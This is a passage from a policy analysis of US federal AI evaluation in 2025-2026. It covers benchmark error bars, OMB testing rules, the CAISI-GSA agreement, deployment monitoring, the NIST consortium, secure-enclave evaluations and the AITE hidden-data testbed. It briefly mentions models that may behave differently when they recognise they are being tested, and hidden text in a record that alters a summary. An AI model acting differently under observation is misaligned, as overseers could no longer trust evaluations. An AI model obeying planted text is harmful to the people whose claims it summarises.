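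It can be hard to define the wider set of questions to which a benchmark score generalizes. GPQA-Diamond, for example, contains only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A score on it can therefore generalize to other science questions that would pass the same filter, but not to graduate-level science as a whole. A mixed model uses only the questions that passed, so its results don't show what the filter removed.

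Questions can also be too similar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to make many versions of each school mathematics problem. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual error bars were about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

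A formula from survey research explains most of this. If each source contributes m questions and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, so ten versions per template increase the variance 7.7 times, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The effect is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two of those projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found error bars on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, that should have been three times as wide.

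An evaluator can add a random effect for each source to the mixed model, but this works only if there are enough sources to show how much they differ. Qiu found that resampling whole templates from a ten-template test gave intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Widening the usual intervals with an estimate of ρ from other data raised that figure to between 93% and 98% on such concentrated tests. CAISI already has results from dozens of models, so it could help smaller evaluators by publishing these correlations for common benchmarks.

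The correction worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 tries succeeds, which is the measure that matters most when an attacker can keep trying. On the ten-template test, Qiu's widened intervals still missed the true value about a quarter of the time.

### What better error bars cannot repair

Every method in AI 800-3 starts from a table of right and wrong answers, so none of them can show that the questions measure the wrong thing. *Validity*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, gives contamination as an example. Models that trained on a programming benchmark's questions can get stable, precise scores that measure memorization instead of programming. The book's *Conclusion* calls reliability a solved problem in the sense that good tools exist for it. Establishing whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure takes subject knowledge and other evidence that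 "no purely statistical procedure can provide".

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the gap between two models can depend on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, the model scored 74%, five points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44%, 16 points behind. DeepSeek may have trained on material related to the public test, or the private test may require different skills, and the error bars on the scores can't show which explanation is right.

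Standard errors also don't account for how the evaluator ran the test. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the model's developer, and without that prompt the scores were 5% to 10% lower. The standard errors it published for the three mathematics tests were between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Asking more questions would have reduced those errors, but it would not have shown that CAISI's first prompt was lowering the model's scores.

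## March 2026: help for agencies that buy and use AI

The AI Action Plan called for five actions on evaluation, the first of which was for NIST to provide guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems themselves. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles shared purchasing for the government, evaluate AI models. CAISI also published a report that month on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems already in use. The White House budget office had already ordered agencies to test AI systems, but neither the agreement nor the report gave them a guideline to follow.

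### The testing that federal rules already require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memorandums on April 3, 2025, more than three months before the AI Action Plan. One covers how agencies use AI and the other how they buy it. Unlike NIST's guidance, both are binding on most federal agencies, though not for national security systems.

The strictest rules in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. The agency must also write an impact assessment that includes a comparison with its existing process, and have someone who did not help develop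 the system review the assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must keep monitoring it for harm and for changes in the system, the data or how people use it.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were doing all this, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the officer certifies them.

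Whether the benefits agency's claim summarizer is high-impact depends on how caseworkers use it. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims. A summary that caseworkers read before opening the file might not qualify. But if busy caseworkers stop opening the files, the summary becomes the basis for their decisions, and the agency will find this out only by watching how they work.

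Agencies can also interpret the definition narrowly. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening job applicants. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact.

The purchasing rules apply to more than high-impact AI. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), agencies must test vendors' products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must let the agency check performance regularly, for example every three or six months. For independent checks, the agency must use test data that it has defined itself and that resembles the real data as closely as possible, and it should keep this data from the vendor. These rules cover contracts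 from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, but not common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

Hidden test data protects against contamination, but data is hard to keep hidden when the model runs on the vendor's computers, which must receive each file to summarize it. The agency can still withhold the answer key, and OMB requires contracts to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. The memorandum on use is less strict and lets an agency that can't examine a model directly give its evaluation data to the vendor and get back the results.

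Neither memorandum specifies how many cases to test, how to score them or what error rate is acceptable. An agency could try ten claims and say it had tested the system. NIST's guidelines were supposed to help with these details.

### The agreement with the General Services Administration

CAISI and GSA announced their agreement on March 18, 2026. It centers on USAi, a platform that GSA offers free to federal agencies so they can try out AI models from different companies. Its tools include chat, code generation and document summarization, according to Hansen in the trade publication MeriTalk, so a benefits agency could use it to compare summarizers before buying one.

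GSA expects CAISI to provide software and advice on methods for evaluating advanced models, choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and testing models by hand in real federal workflows. Help with benchmarks would address problems that a buyer might easily miss, such as a test that doesn't match the agency's task or one model outscoring another by chance.

Hands-on testing is outside the scope of AI 800-2, CAISI's January draft guideline, which covers only automated benchmarks. To find out whether the summaries help, the benefits agency might have some caseworkers process claims with them and others without, then compare the two groups' speed and mistakes.

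Hansen reported that CAISI itself would choose the benchmarks and do the hands-on testing, but GSA's announcement gives CAISI a supporting role. This division of work suits a center with a small budget, because GSA can test a model once for many agencies. Shared tests can't cover every agency's needs, though. GSA might find that a model summarizes documents well without learning whether it catches every diagnosis in a disability file. An agency with an unusual task therefore needs instructions for making its own test more than it needs GSA's results.

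NIST may not see writing such specialized tests as its job. Hansen recalls that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted NIST to focus on standards and a common evaluation framework and leave sector-specific metrics to industry. That could work for banking, where many companies need similar tests, but few companies have a reason to develop a test for federal disability claims.

It is also unclear how GSA tested models before the agreement. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not respond to questions about the agency's current practices, how it would grade models or whether it would publish the results.

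### The promised guidelines and checklists

The agreement was NIST's most direct response to the plan's first action. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), NIST promised guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterward, in line with agencies' "distinct missions and operations", a phrase from the plan. In its own announcement, GSA promised "clear evaluation guidelines and checklists" that other agencies could use. Neither announcement set a delivery date.

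By early December 2026, almost nine months later, there was no public sign of the guidelines, checklists or tools. NIST's list of CAISI news includes the agreement and, after it, evaluations of Chinese models, guidance on responding to incidents and a draft on uplift, but nothing more for agencies buying AI. This is weak evidence because the list may be incomplete.

GSA may also have shared material with agencies privately, since OMB had told it to build an online repository of purchasing advice that only executive-branch agencies can use. Private checklists would still fall short of the plan, which called for NIST to publish its guidelines. Outside evaluators could not check private checklists for mistakes, and state governments could not borrow them.

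GSA made more visible progress on contract terms. In March it published a draft clause that, according to FedScoop, would have given the government the right to evaluate contractors' AI systems. It revised the clause substantially in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June version covered contracts where a language model processes government data. It also applied to developers and service providers that had not signed the main contract. This matters to an agency that buys through a reseller, because the developer may have information that the reseller lacks.

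GSA then issued the clause without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Two rounds of changes may have altered or removed the evaluation rights in the March draft. Even the strongest version would only give an agency access to a system, and agency staff would still have to work out what to test.

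### Why a test before purchase is not enough

A system can pass a fair test and do worse later, without changing, because its inputs change. Engineers call this change in inputs data drift. Suppose the benefits agency's model A misses a diagnosis in every faded scan and in no other file. Faded scans made up 30 of the 300 test files, so 90% of the summaries were complete. If the agency then starts on a backlog of old paper claims and faded scans rise to a quarter of its files, only 75% of the summaries will be complete.

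*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report numbered NIST AI 800-4, gives other reasons to keep checking. Most tests before release are run in controlled settings, which can't reproduce all the ways people will use a system. Models also answer inconsistently, so a problem may not appear during the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, raises the suspicion that some models behave differently in real use.

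The vendor can also replace the model with a new version. OMB encourages agencies to require that new versions meet a performance standard before release, and that the vendor go back to the old version if the new one fails. The benefits agency could test a new version by running its 300 test files again. But those files contain too few faded scans to represent the backlog, so the agency would also need to check recent claims.

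Checking recent claims takes a lot of staff time because somebody has to read the files to know what the summaries left out. If caseworkers check 100 random files a month and the true rate is 90%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. That is enough to notice a fall to 75%, but a fall to 87% would look like chance. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 384 files a month, more than the 300 in the original test. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who found that correct answers for checking a deployed system are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

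### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

CAISI collected most of the evidence for AI 800-4 before the AI Action Plan existed. It held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest, for the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 people. CAISI also reviewed 87 papers released by June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. At the largest workshop, CAISI asked participants to propose their own categories before showing them its draft.

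The report is therefore a record of what practitioners found difficult in mid-2025, and it does not test any monitoring method. It distinguishes six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply them to the benefits agency:

| Kind of monitoring | Question | What the agency might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How many recent summaries include every diagnosis |
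| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How often it slows down or stops on busy days |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and useful to people? | Whether caseworkers still open the files |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Whether hidden text in a medical record can change a summary |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Whether the vendor keeps medical data longer than allowed |
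| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups of claimants now wait longer |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop participants' comments than of the papers, and security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean researchers have neglected human factors. That would be a serious gap for agencies, because OMB's high-impact rules depend on how much a decision relies on the AI system. Asking staff about that reliance may not be enough, since one participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

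The most basic complaint was that practitioners had no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure, what baseline performance to use, and how far a system could fall below it before someone should step in. They also lacked clear procedures for reporting incidents. Companies have little incentive to report their own, and each public database of AI incidents uses different criteria.

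The benefits agency would face several other problems. To check summaries, it must keep records that contain private medical information. It may not know if caseworkers use AI tools through personal accounts. It may have no one qualified to run the monitoring, and experts are hard to hire. One workshop participant said that an organization could take months to approve even a study exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

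Participants also disagreed or were uncertain about who should do the monitoring and how often. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" OMB's suggestion of a check every three or six months is only an example, and the right interval depends on how quickly the model and the claims change. A fixed schedule would leave a new model version released the day after a check unexamined until the next one.

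AI 800-4 is a useful list of what to think about and where research is needed, but it is not a guideline, and it reports repeated requests for more guidance. Agencies learned in March 2026 that monitoring still lacked validated methods, yet by April 3 they had to document that they were monitoring their high-impact systems.

### How well NIST's help fits the rules

For the benefits agency, the help that NIST has published since the AI Action Plan is strongest in the middle of the process, once the agency has a test and needs to run it:

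| What the agency must do or decide | What OMB provides | What NIST has published since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the use is high-impact | A definition and a list of examples | No specific guidance |
| Build a test from its own files | A requirement to use data it has defined for independent checks | Draft advice on choosing a benchmark, but little on building one |
| Run the test and report the result | A requirement to test | Draft guidance in AI 800-2 and statistical methods in AI 800-3 |
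| Whether the score is good enough | No pass mark | No pass mark |
| Monitor the system in use | A requirement to monitor high-impact AI | A list of problems in AI 800-4 |

NIST could show agencies how to set their own pass marks. A single mark for the whole government would be unreasonable, since a missed diagnosis matters more than a clumsy sentence in a press release. The benefits agency might start by measuring how often caseworkers miss a diagnosis when they work without AI. OMB already asks agencies for a comparison with the existing process, and a worked example from NIST would show them how to do it properly.

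By early December 2026, NIST had not publicly delivered the plan's first action, if that means a finished guideline that agency staff can apply. It had delivered part of one, the draft AI 800-2. Finishing that draft and adding a chapter on how to build a test would probably help agencies more than another survey of open problems.

### Whether agencies use NIST's work

The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, audited the AI Action Plan as of August 27, 2026. It counted a recommendation as completed if the administration had produced the public document, program or other administrative output the recommendation called for. Of the 103 recommendations, it judged 7 completed, 54 partly implemented and 9 in progress. It could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. The Wilson Center acknowledges that the audit measures government activity more than results.

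The Wilson Center considered model evaluation one of the areas with more progress because CAISI had published several evaluations. But it found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI, protect critical infrastructure or make other decisions. It suggested this could be because the AI industry itself is confused about which benchmarks are relevant.

A simpler explanation is that CAISI's published evaluations are of little use to federal buyers. The three that the Wilson Center lists are of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3), while OMB tells agencies to maximize their use of American AI. An agency choosing between two American summarization tools would learn little from a report on GLM-5.2, even if it trusted every number. Agencies could also be using CAISI's advice without leaving a public record.

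The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. In April 2026, it found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it. As a result, the agencies were not prepared to contribute to the shared repository, including GSA, which was responsible for building it.

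If an agency doesn't record what it learned from buying AI, the next buyer may repeat its mistakes. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports GAO's warning that this makes it harder for agencies to improve their testing and reuse contract terms that worked. Federal use of AI reportedly more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, so the problem could affect a growing number of purchases. GAO's finding does not mean that the four agencies failed to test what they bought.

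GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policy to require staff to collect these lessons, and all four agreed. Veterans Affairs also handles disability claims, so its experience could be especially useful to the benefits agency. A record of how its staff chose test files, which errors they found and what the checking cost would provide some of the practical detail missing from NIST's guidance.

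## Outside evaluators, the consortium and a testbed with hidden data, 2025 to 2026

The White House wanted other groups besides federal agencies in its evaluations ecosystem. The AI Action Plan called on CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year, and on the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium, whose members are mostly companies, universities and nonprofits. Outside evaluators, meaning groups that test AI systems and are neither the developer nor the government, contributed to NIST's work in 2025 and 2026, mainly with comments, expertise and tests. There is much less evidence that NIST brought them together regularly.

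### Six ways of taking part

Taking part could mean anything from emailing a comment to writing a test that the government runs. By March 2026, NIST had received about 400 submissions on the security of AI agents alone, but a large number of comments says little about how much influence the commenters had. The forms of participation differ a lot in what they left behind:

| Form | Who took part | What the public can see |
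|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Companies, researchers and civil rights groups | Comments on AI 800-2 that their writers posted |
| Attending a workshop | Outside experts and consortium members, on monitoring AI in use | AI 800-4, which reports what they said |
| Joining the consortium | About 190 organizations in October 2026 | A list of members |
| Signing a research agreement | METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, OpenMined and several universities | Names of some partners and the general purpose |
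| Submitting a model | Developers with CAISI testing agreements | A few accounts of flaws that developers fixed |
| Building a test | Universities, and Scale AI with a chemistry benchmark | Scores on some of the tests |

The research agreements probably matter most to the quality of CAISI's testing. Many are CRADAs (cooperative research and development agreements), contracts under which a federal laboratory and an outside organization work on a problem together. According to NIST's slides, agreements with outside groups give CAISI access to private benchmarks and to company data on how widely people use AI. They also let CAISI share benchmarks it has improved.

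Evaluators seem to get less in return. NIST lists early access to models as a benefit of CAISI's separate agreements with developers, the British institute and GSA. METR can therefore give CAISI a test without gaining the right to run it on an unreleased model, and still has to negotiate access with each developer.

### The twice-yearly meetings

The December 2025 gathering in San Diego is the one event in the public record that resembles the meetings the White House asked for. CAISI hosted it alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its subject, automated evaluation, fits the request, but NIST did not mention any other federal agencies or say how many people attended. The discussions fed into the international network's preliminary consensus on evaluation. According to UK AISI, one point of agreement was that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they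 develop or run a test.

If San Diego counts, which is a generous reading, CAISI held one of the two meetings due by July 2026. Web searches and NIST's March slides show no regular series and no clear candidate for the second. The slides mention a workshop on classifying the ways AI agents use tools, but give no date or attendance. They also describe online roundtables that NIST organized with the White House science office on barriers to AI adoption in health care, finance and education. NIST planned to use the roundtables to choose future CAISI evaluation projects, which gave outsiders some say in what CAISI tests, but the roundtables were about adopting AI rather than how to build an evaluation.

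CAISI may have held other meetings in private, but researchers who weren't invited would have learned nothing from them.

### The consortium's long pause

The consortium, which had grown to more than 280 members, did even less in public. In November 2025, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* still listed the consortium under its old name and as closed to new applicants. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had never published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

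On May 29, 2026, ten months after the AI Action Plan, NIST renamed the group, widened its purpose to include AI innovation and adoption, and invited new members. In NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published that July, the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had happened for some time. NIST planned six task groups:

- one to write "zero drafts" of testing standards, which are early versions for private standards organizations to finish;
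- one to write templates for documenting datasets, models and tests;
- one to identify and rank the gaps in evaluation science;
- one to develop tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA testing program;
- one to work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on flaws in language models that intelligence analysts might use;
- one, restarted from the old consortium, to share insights on measurement for chemical and biological security.

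The first two groups have the best chance of producing what the White House asked for, because different organizations can use the same standard or template and compare the results. The group on gaps could easily repeat CAISI's work, since CAISI had already published 21 open questions. Only the chemical and biological group clearly deals with severe risks from frontier models, and its stated task is to share insights, not to build a test. No group has the task of measuring how much models help hackers or whether the models would evade human control.

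NIST can also set up separate groups for national-security research. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST alone would decide which members could join them and would add security requirements.

The consortium's member list, which NIST updated on October 20, 2026, includes many of the best-known outside testers of frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research, FAR AI, Gray Swan, Irregular and RAND, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which criticized the scope of AI 800-2, is also a member. The list has about 190 entries, roughly 90 fewer than the total NIST gave in May. NIST has not explained the drop. One likely reason is that existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay, and some may have declined or been slow to do so.

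Members can't easily tell the public what the group is doing. The amended agreement limits them to a prepared statement about the consortium, and NIST tells them to submit outside articles, such as op-eds, for its review before publication. On its application page, NIST promises the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members. Some confidentiality makes sense for a group that discusses biological weapons, but it is hard to see why one that writes documentation templates needs the same rules.

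As of early December 2026, NIST's consortium pages listed no meeting dates, attendance figures or finished work since the restart, and web searches found none elsewhere. NIST has reorganized the consortium, but outsiders can't confirm that the task groups have met. NIST also has not published a "proven" technique or metric from the group, which was the purpose of the White House's request.

### Testing a model when both sides have secrets

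An evaluator and a developer each have something to protect, even when they want to work together. If the evaluator sends questions through the developer's online service, the developer sees them and might later train on them, even by accident. If the developer instead hands over the model's weights, it risks losing its most valuable property. Contracts and promises not to keep records reduce these risks, but each side still has to trust the other.

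On March 27, 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to run rigorous tests when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, possibly because of company secrets, data protection or national security. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes free software for this problem. NIST also wants to use the work to measure how much AI improves productivity, which often requires data from inside a business.

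OpenMined's method uses a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory with keys that never leave the chip. Even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organizations can use an enclave to test a model. Suppose the benefits agency wants to try a company's model on 300 confidential claim files:

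1. The agency or the company rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud provider. Renting it gives that party only one special power, which is to turn it off.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software running in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hash using a secret that the manufacturer built in, which proves that it came from a genuine chip. The agency and the company each check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect. If the software is open source, they can build their own copy to find out what the hash should be.
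3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions, such as invented claim files and a mock model. Each can then write and debug its code without seeing the real material.
4. The agency uploads its files and scoring code, and the company uploads its model and the code that runs it. Everything travels encrypted.
5. Each side reads the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, but those parts can use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.
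6. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, delivers the results to whomever they agreed on, and shuts down.

The agency tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the company its files. If the agency receives the summaries as well as a score, caseworkers can check them for mistakes that the scoring program missed. This setup would help agencies follow OMB's advice to keep test data from vendors. It would also suit weapons tests, where the questions themselves can be dangerous.

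The method still requires the agency to trust that the chip maker and the cloud provider won't work together against it, and that the approved software has no security hole.

### Trials of the method

OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the partners used public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public biology dataset for the institute's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes, but moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, discussing and approving the code, even though everyone was on the same call.

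The first test with real secret data came two years later. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that outside groups had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in an enclave. One group, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

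This is good evidence that companies will put real models and benchmarks into such a system. It is weaker evidence that the system would protect an evaluator from a developer it distrusts, for reasons that Trask and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Google's model relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not check all of the code against an approved list. Google, whose model was being tested, also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what software was running. This weakens the usual argument for trusting an enclave, which is that the cloud provider has no reason to cheat.

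The pilot was also small. It ran Flash Lite, a lightweight model, on one graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between those machines could reveal secrets about a model. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing speed, since the encryption slows the hardware by less than 5%.

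CAISI was not part of the August pilot. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks many partners and funders but not CAISI. Web searches turn up no test, software or paper from CAISI's own agreement with OpenMined, and NIST never gave a date for any. Eight months is a short time for research, especially since human approvals are the slowest part. CAISI could speed up those approvals by publishing a standard contract and a list of approved functions, so that evaluators don't have to renegotiate them for every test.

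### NIST's testbed with hidden data

A simpler way to protect a test is to give it to a neutral organization that both sides trust. In July 2026, NIST launched a program of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division organizes it, not CAISI. The program belongs to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, which also runs the public webinars.

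AITE is meant to prevent contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues that found contamination inflates the scores of larger models more. On a public benchmark, developers download the questions and run the test themselves. In AITE, they send the model to NIST, which runs it on data they never receive, so the questions can't end up in a later model's training data.

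This protection works only if the data was secret to begin with, so NIST asks data providers for original datasets that nobody else can access. However, keeping the data hidden also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answers in the key. Experts have found many faulty questions in public benchmarks, so NIST should have someone independent check its hidden test data.

Organizations can take part by providing a model or data. To enter a model, a developer contacts NIST, accepts the participation agreement and evaluation rules, and makes the model work with the program's software interface. NIST (2026) promises in its road map to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. NIST's *FAQs* add that the agency will protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive but unclassified material. After testing, NIST publishes each eligible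 model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

NIST's promise to post results for every submitted system prevents another way of inflating scores. Trask and colleagues report that a leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best score would then be about three points too high on average, just by luck. If NIST posts all 27 results, readers can see how many versions the developer tried. Repeated attempts could still help a developer, because each score shows whether a change to the model worked on the hidden data.

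An organization that provides data gets measurements of top models on its own task without running the test. That could suit the benefits agency, which has claim files but little testing expertise. But the agency would probably have to wait, because NIST plans to accept only "a very limited number" of new tests in the first of four phases and will favor those that are easy to add and likely to have a large impact. It has set no dates for the later phases, in which it hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

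### The first three tests

AITE began with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Each covers a basic skill that NIST intends to build on with harder tasks.

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. Experts tune them largely by trial and error, which becomes impractical as the devices grow. In the quantum dot test, the model receives part of a measurement plot and estimates the probability that it shows one dot, two dots or none. In the genomics test, the model receives an image of a small region of the human genome and a list of variants, or differences from a reference genome, and determines whether all the variants were identified correctly. In the public safety test, it receives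 three frames from a video and determines whether they contain evidence of an emergency.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one model in mid-August 2026, under the name "Example Model 1". It is an open-source model from fall 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

| Test | Items | Measure | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
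| Genomics | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Example Model 1's genomics score is worse than guessing. NIST averages the share of correct lists that the model rejects and the share of incorrect lists that it accepts. A model that accepted every list would score 0.5, the average of 0% and 100%. Example Model 1 did worse, and the confidence interval is too narrow for chance to explain the difference.

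Example Model 1 may have done no better than a simple guess on quantum dots. If each plot has one correct state and NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities, a model that always gave each state a probability of one third would be off by 2/3 for the correct state and by 1/3 for each of the other two. Its error would be (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ÷ 3, or 0.22, which is lower than Example Model 1's 0.27. NIST could make its results much easier to interpret by printing the score of a simple guess beside each model's score.

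The public safety score looks much better, but its meaning depends on how heavily the test penalizes missed emergencies compared with false alarms. If emergencies are rare and false alarms carry a high penalty, a model could score well by almost never flagging an emergency.

The scores mainly show that the testing system runs. They come from one unnamed model, so they can't show how good AI is at these tasks, and NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data. NIST planned to begin the evaluation period in August, but no results from an outside participant appear to be public as of early December. The three tests don't measure dangerous abilities. NIST could use the same arrangement for secret questions about hacking or chemistry if developers were willing to send it their strongest models.

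### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that keeps its questions secret may still depend on the developer whose model it tests. The developer usually decides which outside group tests the model, what access to give and whether to pay for another test next year. An evaluator may fear losing the next contract if it reports a dangerous ability. A developer can also pick a group it expects to be lenient. Even an honest evaluator has trouble convincing the public when its income comes from the company it judges.

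In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed an independent clearinghouse for AI evaluations in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*. They wrote that AI safety claims "rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors", unlike safety claims about cars, aircraft or medicines. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI and the British institute also test models and the developers don't pay them. But CAISI's testing is voluntary, so developers still decide whether to take part.

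Garcia and Siegel Singh want a federal clearinghouse between developers and evaluators that would oversee AI auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system and help new auditors enter the market. The clearinghouse's most important power would be assigning an auditor to each job, since an auditor has less reason to please a developer that can't choose or dismiss it.

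They prefer this to having an agency do all the testing because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This argument also counts against their proposal, because the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, and an administration that can pressure an agency might also be able to pressure the clearinghouse.

Another objection is that the fees are voluntary. A developer that expects a bad result could stay out, leaving the system to test mostly companies that expect to do well. Joining would have to bring some benefit, such as easier sales to the government or cheaper insurance. Financial auditing is only a partial precedent. American public companies must have their accounts audited, and a national board oversees the auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own. Assigning auditors would go further than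 financial auditing does, and developers would probably resist it.

Assignment could also make some tests worse. Few groups know how to test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and a neutral process might assign that test to a firm that has never run one. The clearinghouse could accredit firms separately for each type of test and choose only among those accredited, but the most specialized fields may have just two or three qualified firms. Developers would also have to let a group they did not choose examine an unreleased model, though secure enclaves could eventually make this easier.

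The most serious difficulty is deciding what an accredited evaluator must be able to do. CAISI's own researchers wrote that many evaluations don't clearly state what they measure, so a certificate could make weak tests seem more reliable than they are. The clearinghouse could avoid this at first by accrediting basic competence, such as keeping full logs, reading transcripts, reporting uncertainty and disclosing conflicts of interest. It could not yet certify that a test predicts real harm.

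None of the AI Action Plan's five actions on evaluation covers how to accredit evaluators or who should pay them. AITE avoids part of the conflict of interest, because NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores itself, but it can't replace specialists in weapons or hacking. NIST could help any future accreditor by finishing AI 800-2, since much of that draft would work as a checklist for competent testing.

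## April to November 2026: frontier testing becomes confidential

Developers do not pay CAISI to test their models, so it avoids one conflict of interest that affects private evaluators. But outsiders can learn from its tests only if it publishes them. Between April and November 2026, the White House created a separate, classified review for models that are good at hacking and kept its rules secret. It also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. CAISI lost two directors in this period.

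### April and May: two directors and three agreements

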